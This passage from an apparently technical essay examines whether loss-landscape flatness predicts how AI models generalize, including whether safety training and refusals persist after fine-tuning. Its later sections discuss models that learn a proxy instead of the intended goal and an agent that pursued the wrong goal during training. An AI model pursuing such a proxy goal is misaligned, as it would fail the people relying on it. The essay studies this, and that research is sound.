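In the two-weight network, changing a by a proportion u and b by a proportion v changes the output from 1 to (1 + u)(1 + v) at every minimum. The new output doesn't depend on the values of a and b, so (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have the same sharpness under this measure. With ρ = 0.1, the worst case is a 7.1% increase in both weights, which raises the output to 1.146 and the loss to 0.011. The average-case value is 0.010. For small ρ, both values are close to ρ².

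Andriushchenko and colleagues show that this works for any rescaling that multiplies individual weights by constants without changing the network's outputs. This includes the rescalings allowed by ReLUs and by normalization layers, which standardize the numbers passing through a network and so cancel the scale of the weights before them.

### Confidence

Adaptive sharpness still falls when a classifier becomes more confident. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. Suppose a network with one weight, w, chooses between two answers and gives the right one a probability of σ(w). This probability is 88% at w = 2 and over 99.99% at w = 10. Cutting the weight by 10% raises the loss by 0.026 at w = 2, but by only 0.00008 at w = 10. Both networks pick the same answer, but the one with the larger weight is over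 300 times flatter by this measure.

Scaling up the output layer can make a network that classifies its training data perfectly look flatter. This doesn't strictly violate P2, because scaling changes the probabilities and therefore the function, but it is a problem for anyone who uses sharpness to predict accuracy.

Logit normalization removes the effect by dividing a classifier's logits, the scores it converts to probabilities, by their standard deviation. Logits of (4, 1, 1) and (40, 10, 10) both become (2.83, 0.71, 0.71), so scaling the output layer no longer matters.

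With only two possible answers, normalization removes everything except which answer scored higher. The loss is then 0.13 for every right answer and 2.13 for every wrong one, however close the scores were. This could hide important differences between chatbots, which usually choose their words at random according to the probabilities. If the wrong answer is a harmful reply, a model that gives it 12% of the time behaves very differently from one that gives it 0.005% of the time.

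### Attention

Most language models are transformers, a type of network that uses attention layers to compute how much each token should draw on the others. An attention layer turns one token into a list of numbers called a query and another into a list called a key. It multiplies the matching entries and adds the products to get a score.

Suppose the input is 1, so the entries of the query and key are the weights themselves. A query of (1, 0) and a key of (1, 0) give a score of 1. A query of (10, 9) and a key of (1, −1) also give a score of 1, because 10 − 9 = 1. Multiplying the query by a matrix and the key by a matching inverse turns the first pair into the second, which leaves the score the same for every input.

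Adaptive sharpness differs between the two pairs because scaling each weight separately can't correct for a change that mixes weights together. In the second pair, two large terms nearly cancel, so raising the 10 by 1% changes the score by 0.1. If the desired score is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, adaptive sharpness at small radii is ρ² for the first pair and 181ρ² for the second.

*Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) calculates that these symmetries make half the weights of a simple attention layer redundant. Most transformers split each attention layer into several smaller "heads", which reduces the share. With 12 heads it is one in 24, which is still nearly 100,000 redundant directions in a layer of typical size for the models tested. The same symmetry appears in low-rank adapters, which fine-tune a language model by adding the product of two small matrices to each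 large one. An adapter's adaptive sharpness therefore depends partly on how that product happens to be factored into two matrices.

Adaptive sharpness can even change when ordinary sharpness doesn't. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a classifier with output weights of 11 and 9 makes the same predictions, and has the same ordinary sharpness, as one with weights of 1 and −1. But adaptive sharpness perturbs each weight in proportion to its size, so its perturbations are about ten times as large when the weights are 11 and 9.

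### Geometric repairs

Several researchers have tried to define flatness so that the symmetries don't change it. In 2021, Henning Petzka and colleagues proposed relative flatness, which is calculated for a single layer, usually the last. It multiplies the curvature between each pair of the layer's neurons by the inner product of their weights, and adds up the results. For the output weight of the two-weight network, this is b² × a², which is 1 at every minimum. According to *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, relative flatness had one of the strongest links with small generalization gaps among the measures Petzka and colleagues compared.

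The Fisher–Rao norm, which Tengyuan Liang and colleagues introduced in 2019, is based on the Fisher information matrix, G, which describes how strongly a model's probabilities respond to changes in its weights. The squared norm, wᵀGw, measures the response when all the weights grow by the same proportion. If both weights of the two-weight network grow by 1%, its output grows by about 2%. Its Fisher–Rao norm is 2 at every minimum if we treat the output as the mean of a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.

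Da Silva and colleagues went furthest with attention. Their geodesic sharpness treats all the equivalent settings of the weights as a single point, and works in four steps:

1. Remove the directions that only lead to equivalent settings. In the two-weight network, that leaves changes in which both weights grow or shrink by the same proportion.
2. Measure the length of a step in a way that the symmetries don't affect.
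3. Move along geodesics, the equivalent of straight lines in a curved space.
4. Find the highest loss within a distance ρ.

Ignoring the curvature of the space gives adaptive sharpness again. Length in step 2 has more than one valid measure, and da Silva and colleagues tried two. At ρ = 0.1, the two-weight network has a sharpness of 0.012 with one and 0.010 with the other. Each value is the same at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so requiring invariance narrows down the possible measures but leaves more than one.

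They tested the measure on three groups of networks. The simplest were 50 "diagonal" networks, each essentially 200 two-weight networks side by side. The others were 72 versions of the image model CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, and 35 versions of the language model BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives Kendall's τ between sharpness and the generalization gap. A positive number means flatter networks tended to generalize better.

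| Networks | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic sharpness, first version | Geodesic sharpness, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| CLIP on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| BERT on MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Taking account of the symmetries made every correlation stronger, so the symmetries had been obscuring part of the relationship. But in two of the three groups, the sharper networks did better. Among the CLIP models, the sharper one of a pair had the smaller gap about 85% of the time. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has limited use for prediction until someone explains why the sign of the correlation differs between groups.

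The size of the largest coefficient may explain the result for the diagonal networks. In a simplified version of the problem, geodesic sharpness at the best solution depends only on that coefficient. In the experiment, 90% of the true solution's coefficients were zero, so a network that found it would have a few large coefficients and would look sharp.

Ahmed and colleagues instead divide the curvature by the Fisher information G, using the trace of G⁻¹H as their measure, where H is the Hessian. Rescaling the weights changes G and H in the same way, so the changes cancel. They report that this measure tracked generalization better than ordinary sharpness in small image classifiers.

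But G has no inverse if some change of weights doesn't change the model's probabilities, as rescaling does not. In the two-weight network, G has an eigenvalue of 0 at every minimum, so the measure is undefined. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* describes the same degeneracy for the symmetries of attention. Ahmed and colleagues' theory assumes that G is invertible near every minimum, but G has no inverse for their digit classifier because the classifier uses ReLUs.

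Even where the inverse exists, it is unclear what the measure would add. When a model's probabilities are accurate, G equals H, so the trace of G⁻¹H is the number of weights, whether the network is good or bad.

In practice, Ahmed and colleagues use only the diagonal entries of the two matrices and add a small damping constant to avoid dividing by zero. They say openly that this version is only approximately invariant. With a damping constant of 0.01, for example, it gives 1.98 at (1, 1) and 1.50 at (10, 0.1), so it ranks the lopsided network as flatter, whereas the ordinary measures rank it as much sharper:

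| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue of the Hessian | 2 | 100.01 |
| Largest rise in loss within a distance of 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Adaptive sharpness, worst-case, ρ = 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Relative flatness of the output weight | 1 | 1 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 2 | 2 |
| Geodesic sharpness, first version, ρ = 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Ahmed and colleagues' estimate, damping 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.50 |

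### Other choices that change the answer

An invariant definition still leaves several settings open, and these can reverse a comparison between two networks.

Measured sharpness depends on the radius, which is how far the weights may move when the rise in loss is measured. For example, the loss might rise by the square of the distance from the bottom of one valley, and 100 times as fast in a narrower valley that levels off after a rise of 0.05. At a distance of 0.01, the narrow valley is 100 times as sharp. At a distance of 0.5, the loss has risen by 0.25 in the wide valley and 0.05 in the narrow one, so the wide valley is five times as sharp. In some of their tests on image transformers, Andriushchenko and colleagues let every weight change by up to 0.2% of its size, but they also tried a range of other radii. There is no theory for choosing the radius relevant to a given shift in the data,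 let alone to a change in a chatbot's users.

Whether sharpness is measured on average or in the worst direction matters just as much. Suppose one network has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 100 and another of the same size has 1,000 nonzero eigenvalues of 1. The first is 100 times as sharp in the worst direction, but the second is ten times as sharp on average.

Average-case and worst-case sharpness also respond differently if training stopped before reaching a minimum, which is normal for large language models. Slopes cancel out in the average because random noise goes uphill as often as downhill. In the worst case, the slope outweighs the curvature at small radii, so we learn very little about flatness from the measurement. For example, with a slope of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, a step of 0.01 raises the loss by 0.001 because of the slope and by only 0.0001 because of the curvature.

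Measured sharpness also depends on which examples are used and how they are grouped. Researchers often compute the worst case separately for small batches and average the results, because this has tended to predict generalization better. Doing so can give a much larger value. Suppose one example pulls a weight w towards 1 and another pulls it towards −1, with losses of (w − 1)²/2 and (w + 1)²/2, and the weight has settled at 0. Moving it by 0.1 raises the average loss by 0.005. If each example gets its own worst move of the same size, the average rise is 0.105, or 21 times as much. For a chatbot, sharpness on everyday conversations may also differ from sharpness on dangerous requests, which are the examples that test whether a refusal is fragile.

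Researchers can also measure sharpness by perturbing the whole network at once or one layer at a time. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) examined blends of CLIP's weights from before and after fine-tuning. The sharpness of the whole network did not capture how well these blends generalized, but sharpness measured layer by layer was informative.

Finally, the loss can score probabilities or count right and wrong answers. An error count has no curvature, because it stays constant until a change to the weights is large enough to flip an answer, and then it jumps. The same network can therefore look smoothly curved under one score and flat with sudden jumps under the other, and some safety basins are visible only when researchers count right and wrong answers.

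A sharpness value for a single model therefore means very little on its own. Andriushchenko and colleagues compare only networks with the same architecture and always measure sharpness on the same training examples, because otherwise the loss surfaces would differ. Such values could not be used to compare chatbots from different companies.

### Why invariance isn't enough

Two networks that compute the same function have the same learned values in every situation, so a score that differs between them can't be a measure of how those values generalize. P2 is therefore necessary.

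But a measure can be invariant to rescaling and still predict generalization poorly. The number of weights in a network doesn't change under rescaling, and it was a poor guide in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. An invariant measure can also reflect a real property of the function that is unrelated to generalization. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* describes training classifiers on synthetic data while varying how tightly the boundary between two classes had to fit. Tighter boundaries produced sharper networks, even when those networks classified new data perfectly. If a safety rule needs a precise boundary, for instance between explaining how a poison works and explaining how to use it, a model that has learned the rule properly might be sharper than one that has learned a crude version.

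Persistence is different, because fine-tuning changes the function only by changing the weights. Suppose a customer fine-tunes the two-weight network on an example where the desired output is 2, using a learning rate of 0.001. One step of gradient descent takes the output from 1 to 1.002 if the weights start at (1, 1), but to 1.1 if they start at (10, 0.1). Both networks computed the same function before the step, yet the step changes the second network's output fifty times as much. This difference can be predicted from ordinary sharpness but not from adaptive sharpness.

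The gap also depends on the training method. Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, initially moves every weight by about the same amount. With steps of 0.001, the outputs become 1.002 and 1.010, so the second changes only about five times as much as the first. A developer who wants to know whether fine-tuning will wear away a model's refusals therefore needs a measure that accounts for both the scale of the weights and the training method customers will use.

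## What sharpness predicts when the data change

P3 extends the claim about flat minima to data unlike the training data, where a failure of learned values would show. The PAC-Bayes bound doesn't support this extension, because it assumes that the data distribution stays the same. Even a model with two weights can show how a change in the data can break the link between flatness and performance.

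### Two features that always agree

Suppose a model predicts a number as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The right answer is always x₁, the intended feature, and x₂ is a proxy. For the assistant that arranges Alice's social life, x₁ would be what Alice wants and x₂ a restaurant table. Each feature has a mean square of 1, and in training the two are identical, so only the sum of the weights affects the predictions. With half the mean squared error as the loss:

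training loss = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly. With (1, 0) the model relies on the intended feature, with (0, 1) on the proxy, and with (0.5, 0.5) on both equally. All four entries of the Hessian are 1 at each of these solutions, so its eigenvalues are always 2 and 0.

Now suppose that x₂ has nothing to do with x₁ in new situations. The loss becomes ½[(w₁ − 1)² + w₂²], and the three solutions perform very differently:

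| Weights | Training loss | Largest eigenvalue | Adaptive sharpness, ρ = 0.1 | Loss once the features separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0.005 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 2 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0.005 | 1 |

Adaptive sharpness, which moves each weight in proportion to its size, is lowest for the even split, so choosing the flattest solution would avoid the worst outcome here but also miss the best one. Adaptive sharpness also gives no reason to prefer (1, 0) to (0, 1). Swapping the two weights leaves the training loss unchanged, so any measure that depends only on that loss and treats both weights the same way must have equal values at those two points.

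A few training examples in which the features differ would distinguish the two solutions by their training loss, but not by their sharpness. If the features are unrelated in 1% of the examples, the training loss is 0.01 at (0, 1) and still 0 at (1, 0). The loss is quadratic, so the Hessian is still the same at both points.

Real features rarely match perfectly and real networks aren't linear, so sharpness could still be a useful guide in practice. Only experiments can settle whether it is.

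### Transformers on unfamiliar data

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the main test of P3. They measured adaptive sharpness on the training data and compared it with the error on ordinary test data and on shifted data, for four collections of networks:

- 56 vision transformers (ViTs) trained on ImageNet with different amounts of regularization. Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%.
- 72 versions of CLIP, an image model that had already learned from a much larger dataset. One was the original and 71 were fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings.
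- 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, the test of whether one sentence follows from another. They differed only in their random seed.
- 400 smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10, half of them ViTs and half ResNets, a common type of convolutional network. The analysis included only those with a training error of 1% or less.

The shifted data for the ImageNet models included sketches, other artistic renditions, photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and the ObjectNet collection. The CIFAR-10 networks classified images with added noise, blur and similar corruptions.

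The table gives Kendall's τ between worst-case adaptive sharpness and test error, at the main radius for each collection. A positive value means flatter models tended to make fewer errors. "Normalized" means the researchers rescaled the logits to remove the effect of confidence. The second row shows additional ViTs pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet.

| Models | Ordinary test data, raw | Shifted data, raw | Ordinary test data, normalized | Shifted data, normalized |
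|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViTs, ImageNet only | −0.42 | −0.45 to −0.27 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.09 |
| ViTs, larger dataset first | −0.10 | −0.07 to 0.11 | −0.48 | −0.51 to −0.33 |
| CLIP | 0.20 | −0.58 to 0.08 | 0.04 | −0.47 to −0.10 |
| BERT | 0.04 | −0.24 to −0.07 | 0.04 | −0.21 to −0.09 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-10 | −0.36 | −0.42 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| ViTs, CIFAR-10 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.20 | −0.23 |

The CLIP results are the clearest evidence against P3. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, flatter models did slightly better (a correlation of 0.20). On the photographs that fool classifiers, the correlation was fairly strong in the opposite direction (−0.58), so the sharper model of a pair made fewer errors about 79% of the time. The models and their sharpness values were the same in both tests, so the reversal came from the change in test data.

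The BERT case is the closest to a question about learned values, because its shifted dataset, HANS, shows which of two rules a model has learned. HANS contains sentence pairs that a model gets wrong if it relies on shared words. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" uses only words from "The lawyer was thanked by the judge", but doesn't follow from it. A model that relies on shared words can do well on MNLI itself, so all 50 copies of BERT had very similar scores there. On the part of HANS about shared words, their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

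The copies differed only in their seed, so differences in training settings can't explain why sharpness failed to identify the good ones. For worst-case sharpness, the correlations on HANS were all weak and slightly negative. One version of average-case sharpness reached −0.58 on the shared-words part, meaning that flatter copies tended to wrongly rely on shared words more often. Doubling the radius weakened this correlation to −0.16, so these results don't show that flatness makes models rely on shortcuts.

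One exception favours flatness. For the 56 ViTs trained only on ImageNet, average-case sharpness with normalized logits had correlations of 0.29 to 0.46 with error on every test set and at all three radii. At 0.46, the flatter model had the lower error in 73% of pairs. But for the ViTs that had trained on the larger dataset first, the correlations were between −0.25 and −0.06. Without normalization, the correlation was also negative for the original 56 at the two smaller radii. Nothing in the training data showed which measure would predict error correctly.

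Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that neither the strong hypothesis (sharpness and generalization correlate closely) nor the weak one (the flattest models generalize well) held in any of these settings. The evidence against the weak hypothesis matters more here because the argument about values needs only that hypothesis. When the researchers pooled the two groups of ViTs, the models trained on more data generalized much better but were about as sharp as the others, or sharper.

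The CIFAR-10 experiments tested whether sharpness is linked to generalization only for convolutional networks, small datasets or networks close to a minimum. The ResNets met all three conditions and still showed no consistent link. Adaptive sharpness did not help. For these networks, ordinary worst-case sharpness had correlations of about 0.3 with test error, no worse than the best adaptive version.

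### Learning rates and mixed groups

The learning rate can explain much of this. In a valley with a curvature of 200, gradient descent settles only if the learning rate is below 2/200, or 0.01. Above that, each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther from it than before, until the weight leaves the valley. In a valley with a curvature of 2, any rate below 1 works. A high learning rate therefore rules out narrow valleys. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness also tended to fall as the learning rate rose.

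Whether a high learning rate helps depends on the task. For ResNets trained from scratch, it often improves generalization, so the flatness that comes with it looks helpful. When developers fine-tune CLIP, a high learning rate overwrites features that the model learned from its much larger original dataset and that work better on unfamiliar images. The flattest versions of CLIP would then be the ones that had lost the most of these features. Error on the shifted data did rise with the learning rate, but nobody has shown that losing these features explains the whole negative correlation.

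When a chatbot fine-tuned on safety examples ends up in a flat region of the loss landscape, the flatness might mean only that the learning rate was high and the model forgot a lot.

The results also depend on which networks are compared. For example, three networks trained without data augmentation (random changes to the training images) might have sharpness values of 1, 2 and 3 and error rates of 28%, 29% and 30%, while three trained with augmentation have sharpness values of 10, 11 and 12 and error rates of 9%, 10% and 11%. Within each group, the flatter network always has the lower error rate. Among all 15 pairs, however, the flatter network has the higher error rate in nine, which gives a τ of −0.2. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. Similarly, among the ResNets, sharpness and test error had a strong positive correlation within groups that shared the same augmentation settings,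 but this correlation mostly disappeared or reversed when Andriushchenko and colleagues compared all the networks together.

The experiments in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* controlled for some of this by training networks in matched sets. Each set began with the same weights and saw the data in the same order, so only the regularization differed. These are the averages over ten runs of a ResNet on CIFAR-10. For both measures on the right, despite the name of the second, a higher number means a sharper network:

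| Training | Test accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Disagreement between runs | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 72.0% | 58.6% | 28.2% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 58.6% | 28.1% | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 66.3% | 16.8% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 68.8% | 12.1% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 71.4% | 6.9% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

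The flattest networks were the least accurate on both clean and corrupted images. Their predictions also differed most often from one network to another, and their confidence was the least reliable. The best networks were more than 100 times as sharp. Even SAM made the networks sharper on both measures while improving their results. SAM lowers the loss at one nearby point, which doesn't guarantee a low value on every measure of sharpness.

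Part of the large difference in sharpness is probably due to the networks' confidence. The unregularized networks classified every training image correctly, while those trained with augmentation and SAM got about 98% right, and these sharpness measures don't normalize the logits. So the experiment may partly show that overconfident networks look flat. That would weaken the suggestion that good solutions are inherently sharp, but it wouldn't support P3, because a developer who chose networks by flatness would still have picked the worst ones.

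The pattern doesn't always hold. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, SAM alone made a ResNet flatter (0.43 against 0.48 on the Fisher–Rao norm) and raised its test accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7%. On CIFAR-10, flatter networks tended to have smaller gaps between training and test accuracy when trained without regularization, but not when trained with augmentation and SAM. The researchers found no level of sharpness that was ideal across architectures and datasets.

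### Why the right measure depends on the data

A universal measure of sharpness may not exist. Andriushchenko and colleagues showed why using diagonal linear networks, in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. If the perturbations are suitably scaled, average-case sharpness at a minimum is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness is the largest of those values.

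Suppose two solutions fit the training data equally well, one with coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and the other with (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The first is flatter on average (its coefficients sum to 1, versus 2), but the second is flatter in the worst direction (its largest coefficient is 0.5, versus 1). The first is probably closer to the truth if only a few inputs matter, and the second if all of them matter a little, but the geometry doesn't determine which is the case.

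Andriushchenko and colleagues then trained 200 of these networks on a problem where 90% of the true coefficients were zero. Average-case sharpness, which suits such problems, had a correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, but worst-case sharpness could rank the networks in the opposite order. To choose between the measures for a chatbot, we would need to know what kind of solution the intended values correspond to, which is part of what we hoped to learn by measuring sharpness.

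A related problem is that basins shrink as the training set grows. Fan and colleagues found that, for image classifiers, the longest distance the weights could move before leaving the basin fell as a power of the number of training examples. With a simple network on MNIST, ten times as many examples shortened the distance by about a third, and this trend held from 60 images to 60,000. On CIFAR-10, the same increase shortened the distance by more than half.

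A larger basin gave little protection when the data changed. Fan and colleagues took trained networks and measured their basins again after adding examples the networks hadn't seen. Both large and small basins shrank quickly, and they often vanished because the loss at the trained weights was already above the threshold. Before that point, there was no clear trend in whether larger or smaller basins shrank faster. In one test, changing only the balance between the classes shrank the basin of a network trained on unbalanced data. If the mix of requests to a chatbot changes in a similar way, we may learn little about the new mix from a basin measured on the old one.

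Another idea is to look for problems in individual layers. Developers sometimes blend the weights of an original model with those of a fine-tuned version, because the blend can be more accurate on unfamiliar images than either model. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* examined nine fine-tuned versions of CLIP. For some versions, blending worked well on the photographs that fool classifiers, but for others every blend was worse than the original.

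In this case, the useful warning sign was an extremely flat layer, one with almost no sharpness. Versions for which blending failed had at least one such layer from the start. In the successful versions, one appeared at the blend with the highest accuracy, just before accuracy began to fall. When the researcher set a random half of the weights in these layers to zero before blending, performance no longer collapsed.

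The evidence is thin, since the detailed layer-by-layer comparison covers only four models. The researcher also measured sharpness on the unfamiliar images, which limits the measure's practical use. A developer who already has labelled examples of the new situations can test the model on them directly.

### Flatness across domains

Research on domain generalization is more favourable to P3. The aim is to train a network on several kinds of data, called domains, so that it does well on a domain left out of training. A standard dataset, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, such as dogs and horses. A network might train on the first three domains and then be tested on whether it recognizes a sketch of a horse.

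*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for seeking flatter minima by averaging weights. Ordinary training tends to stop near the edge of a flat region, so a small change in the loss surface can leave the network on a steep slope. SWAD averages the weights after every update, from when the loss on held-out data first stops improving until it starts to rise. The average should be closer to the middle of the region.

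Across five datasets, average accuracy on the unseen domains was 63.3% with ordinary training, 65.3% with the best earlier methods and 66.9% with SWAD. Cha and colleagues also found that, on PACS, SWAD's solutions were flatter than those of SAM, ordinary training and an older averaging method, on both the training domains and the unseen one. SAM and the older averaging method also improved accuracy on unseen domains, while popular techniques that improve accuracy on familiar data without seeking flatness, such as blending pairs of training images, did not. This is some evidence that flatness was responsible for the gains.

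The evidence is inconclusive, because averaging also combines what a network learned at different points in training, which could help whether or not the result is flat. The flatness measurements also used steps of a fixed length, so they depend on the scale of the weights. But the results are a good reason to try the method when the data are likely to change.

The theory behind SWAD is weaker than the experiments. Cha and colleagues prove a bound for losses between 0 and 1:

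loss on the new domain < highest training loss within a distance γ + ½ × divergence + sampling term

The first term on the right is low at a flat minimum. The divergence measures how different the training domains are from the new one, on a scale from 0 to 2. It doesn't depend on the weights, so flatness can't reduce it. If a program can almost always tell photographs from sketches, the divergence between them is close to 2, so half of it is close to 1. The bound then guarantees only that the loss is below a number near or above 1, which was already certain. The same happens in the two-feature example, because the features are identical in training and almost never afterwards.

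The sampling term is no better. PACS has about 10,000 images, and the network has about 23 million weights. Even if the space of possible weights were only three times as wide as γ, one part of the term would bring it to about 50.

The bound also assumes that the same input has the same right answer in every domain. This is reasonable for pictures of horses but less so for requests to a chatbot. The right response to a question about the lethal dose of a drug may be an answer in a hospital's system and a refusal in an app for teenagers. Unless the input includes that context, the assumption is false. Cha and colleagues note that the bound can be extended to cover labels that differ between domains, but this adds another term that flatness can't reduce.

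Ballas and Diou (2026), in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, argue that flatness is only half of what matters. Each domain has its own loss, and at the weights that are best on average, the gradients of these losses can still point in different directions. Ballas and Diou assume that the training domains and the new ones are random draws from the same pool of possible domains, and that training ends with a little random noise in the weights. The expected excess loss is then approximately:

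tr(H⁻¹Σ) / 2K + ½σ² tr(H)

H is the average Hessian, Σ is the covariance of the domains' gradients, K is the number of training domains and σ is the size of the noise. The first term is large when the domains' gradients differ widely, and the second is large when the minimum is sharp. Because the first term contains the inverse of H, making a minimum flatter without changing Σ raises the first term and lowers the second.

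With one weight, the first term has the same form as the excess loss from tilting a parabola. Suppose there are four training domains, the noise is 0.01, and the wide and narrow valleys again have curvatures of 2 and 200. If the slopes vary between domains with a standard deviation of 2, the excess loss is 0.25 in the wide valley, 20 times the 0.0125 in the narrow one. If the standard deviation is only 0.02, the excess loss is 0.01 in the narrow valley, 80 times the 0.000125 in the wide one.

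Ballas and Diou prove the general version with a counterexample. In a family of quadratic losses, they can make the curvature as small as they like while the alignment term grows without limit, and vice versa.

The second term in the formula comes only from the noise, so if σ is zero, flatness has no benefit and the first term alone favours high curvature. The theorem therefore supports flatness only when the weights undergo small changes, which bears more on whether learned values persist than on how they carry over to new situations. The theorem also requires a Hessian with no zero eigenvalues, which networks with rescaling symmetries don't have.

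Agreement between domains doesn't solve the two-feature problem either. If the features are identical in every training domain, all the gradients are zero at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the domains agree at the wrong solution, (0, 1), as well as the right one. They would disagree at (0, 1) only if at least one domain separated the features. Assuming that new domains come from the same pool helps only if the training sample includes such a domain.

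Ballas and Diou turned the idea into a training method called SAGE. It modifies SAM's uphill step to explore more directions, and adds more noise to the updates when the domains' gradients disagree. They fine-tuned CLIP on the same five datasets as Cha and colleagues. Average accuracy on unseen domains was 75.5% with ordinary training, 76.2% with SAM, 77.1% with an earlier method that targets agreement between gradients, and 78.9% with SAGE.

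Ballas and Diou also tried removing parts of SAGE on one of the datasets. Accuracy fell from 87.1% to 86.8% without the noise that depends on disagreement, and to 86.3% without the change to the uphill step. SAM scored 85.4% there. So most of the improvement over SAM on that dataset seems to come from the change to the uphill step, which is aimed at curvature, although Ballas and Diou emphasize having both parts. They acknowledge that they haven't proved that either part reduces the term it is meant to reduce.

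### Fine-tuning and following instructions

Within a single fine-tuning setup, flatness may have some predictive value. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model more than 1,300 times on different instruction datasets and trained a predictor of the resulting scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The predictor used 24 features of the data and of the first 100 training steps. One feature estimated flatness from how much the loss changed when the weights changed. It was one of the two most important features, and successful runs tended to be flatter. With all 24 features, the predictor came within three percentage points of the real score on 95.1% of 370 held-out runs.

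Flatness may not have been essential to this result. Using only the ten features from the first 100 steps, including flatness, gave a typical error of 3.38 points, while a simpler baseline that used only how fast the loss fell had an error of 3.33. The learning rate and the quality of the data also varied between runs, and either could affect both flatness and the final score. Luo and colleagues caution that a different base model may need its own calibration runs.

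The most encouraging result for P3 comes from robotics. In *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zhang and Bisk (2026) studied models that use camera images and a written instruction to control a robot arm. Developers start with a model that understands images and language, then fine-tune it on demonstrations. If every demonstration in a scene shows the robot picking up the cream cheese, it may still pick up the cream cheese when someone asks for the butter.

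This is close to the two-feature example. The scene and the instruction always go together in the demonstrations, so a model can rely on either, and the difference appears only when someone gives a new instruction in a familiar scene. Zhang and Bisk tested 138 simulated tasks of this kind, from three benchmarks. All the models below had the same demonstrations, and the percentages are average success rates:

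| Fine-tuning method | Sharpness | LIBERO-PRO | LangGap | LIBERO-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adapters | 0.032 | 29.7% | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| Lower learning rate | 0.022 | 35.6% | 33.2% | 48.5% |
| Lower rate, weight decay | 0.021 | 37.7% | 34.4% | 48.7% |
| Lower rate, weight averaging | 0.015 | 34.6% | 35.1% | 46.4% |
| Lower rate, SAM | 0.010 | 42.2% | 35.5% | 51.4% |
| Lower rate, averaging and SAM | 0.012 | 43.6% | 38.2% | 53.3% |

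Six methods make 15 possible pairs, and the flatter method in the pair had the higher success rate in 12 of them on LIBERO-PRO, 14 on LangGap and 12 on LIBERO-CF. That is a strong association for six methods, but there were exceptions. Weight averaging gave a flatter model than weight decay but did worse on two benchmarks, and the best method overall wasn't the flattest. SAM also helped on a real robot, where the average success rate across five scenes, each with a new instruction, was 13.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 36.3% with SAM.

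On LIBERO-PRO, the standard fine-tuned model succeeded about 26% of the time. Lowering the learning rate raised this to 35.6%, and then adding SAM raised it to 42.2%, so more than half of the improvement came from the lower learning rate.

Flatness can't distinguish the intended feature from the proxy, but Zhang and Bisk suggest that SAM helps by preserving what the model had already learned. The original model could already tell butter from cream cheese, and its internal representations of different objects formed separate clusters. Ordinary fine-tuning disrupted these clusters, while SAM left them largely intact. This could also explain the opposite result for CLIP. There, the flatter models had often been trained with high learning rates, which damaged the original features. In the robot experiments, the methods in the main comparison shared a learning-rate schedule, and the flatter models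 seem to have kept more of the original features. Nobody has tested this explanation on both sets of models, but it fits the evidence better than a general rule that flat models perform well in new situations.

The two-feature model shows why the starting point matters. If earlier training leaves the weights at (0.8, 0), gradient descent on the ambiguous examples takes them to (0.9, 0.1), and the loss is 0.01 when the features separate. From (0, 0.8), the same examples lead to (0.1, 0.9) and a loss of 0.81. The final Hessian and the adaptive sharpness are identical in both cases.

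## Simple solutions and wrong goals

No measure of flatness can prove P4, the claim that low loss in new situations means a model has learned the intended values. But a weaker claim might be true: among solutions that fit the training data about equally well, the flattest one usually has the intended goal.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the measure with the firmest theory for testing this. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights produce the same function. Researchers tracked the LLC of an agent whose goal changed during training and found that it was lower while the agent pursued the wrong goal.

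### What the LLC measures

Lau, Furman and colleagues define the LLC by volume in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). Start at a minimum, choose a tolerance ε, and measure the volume V(ε) of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume usually follows a power law:

V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. When λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly as the standard gets stricter, so many nearby settings remain good enough.

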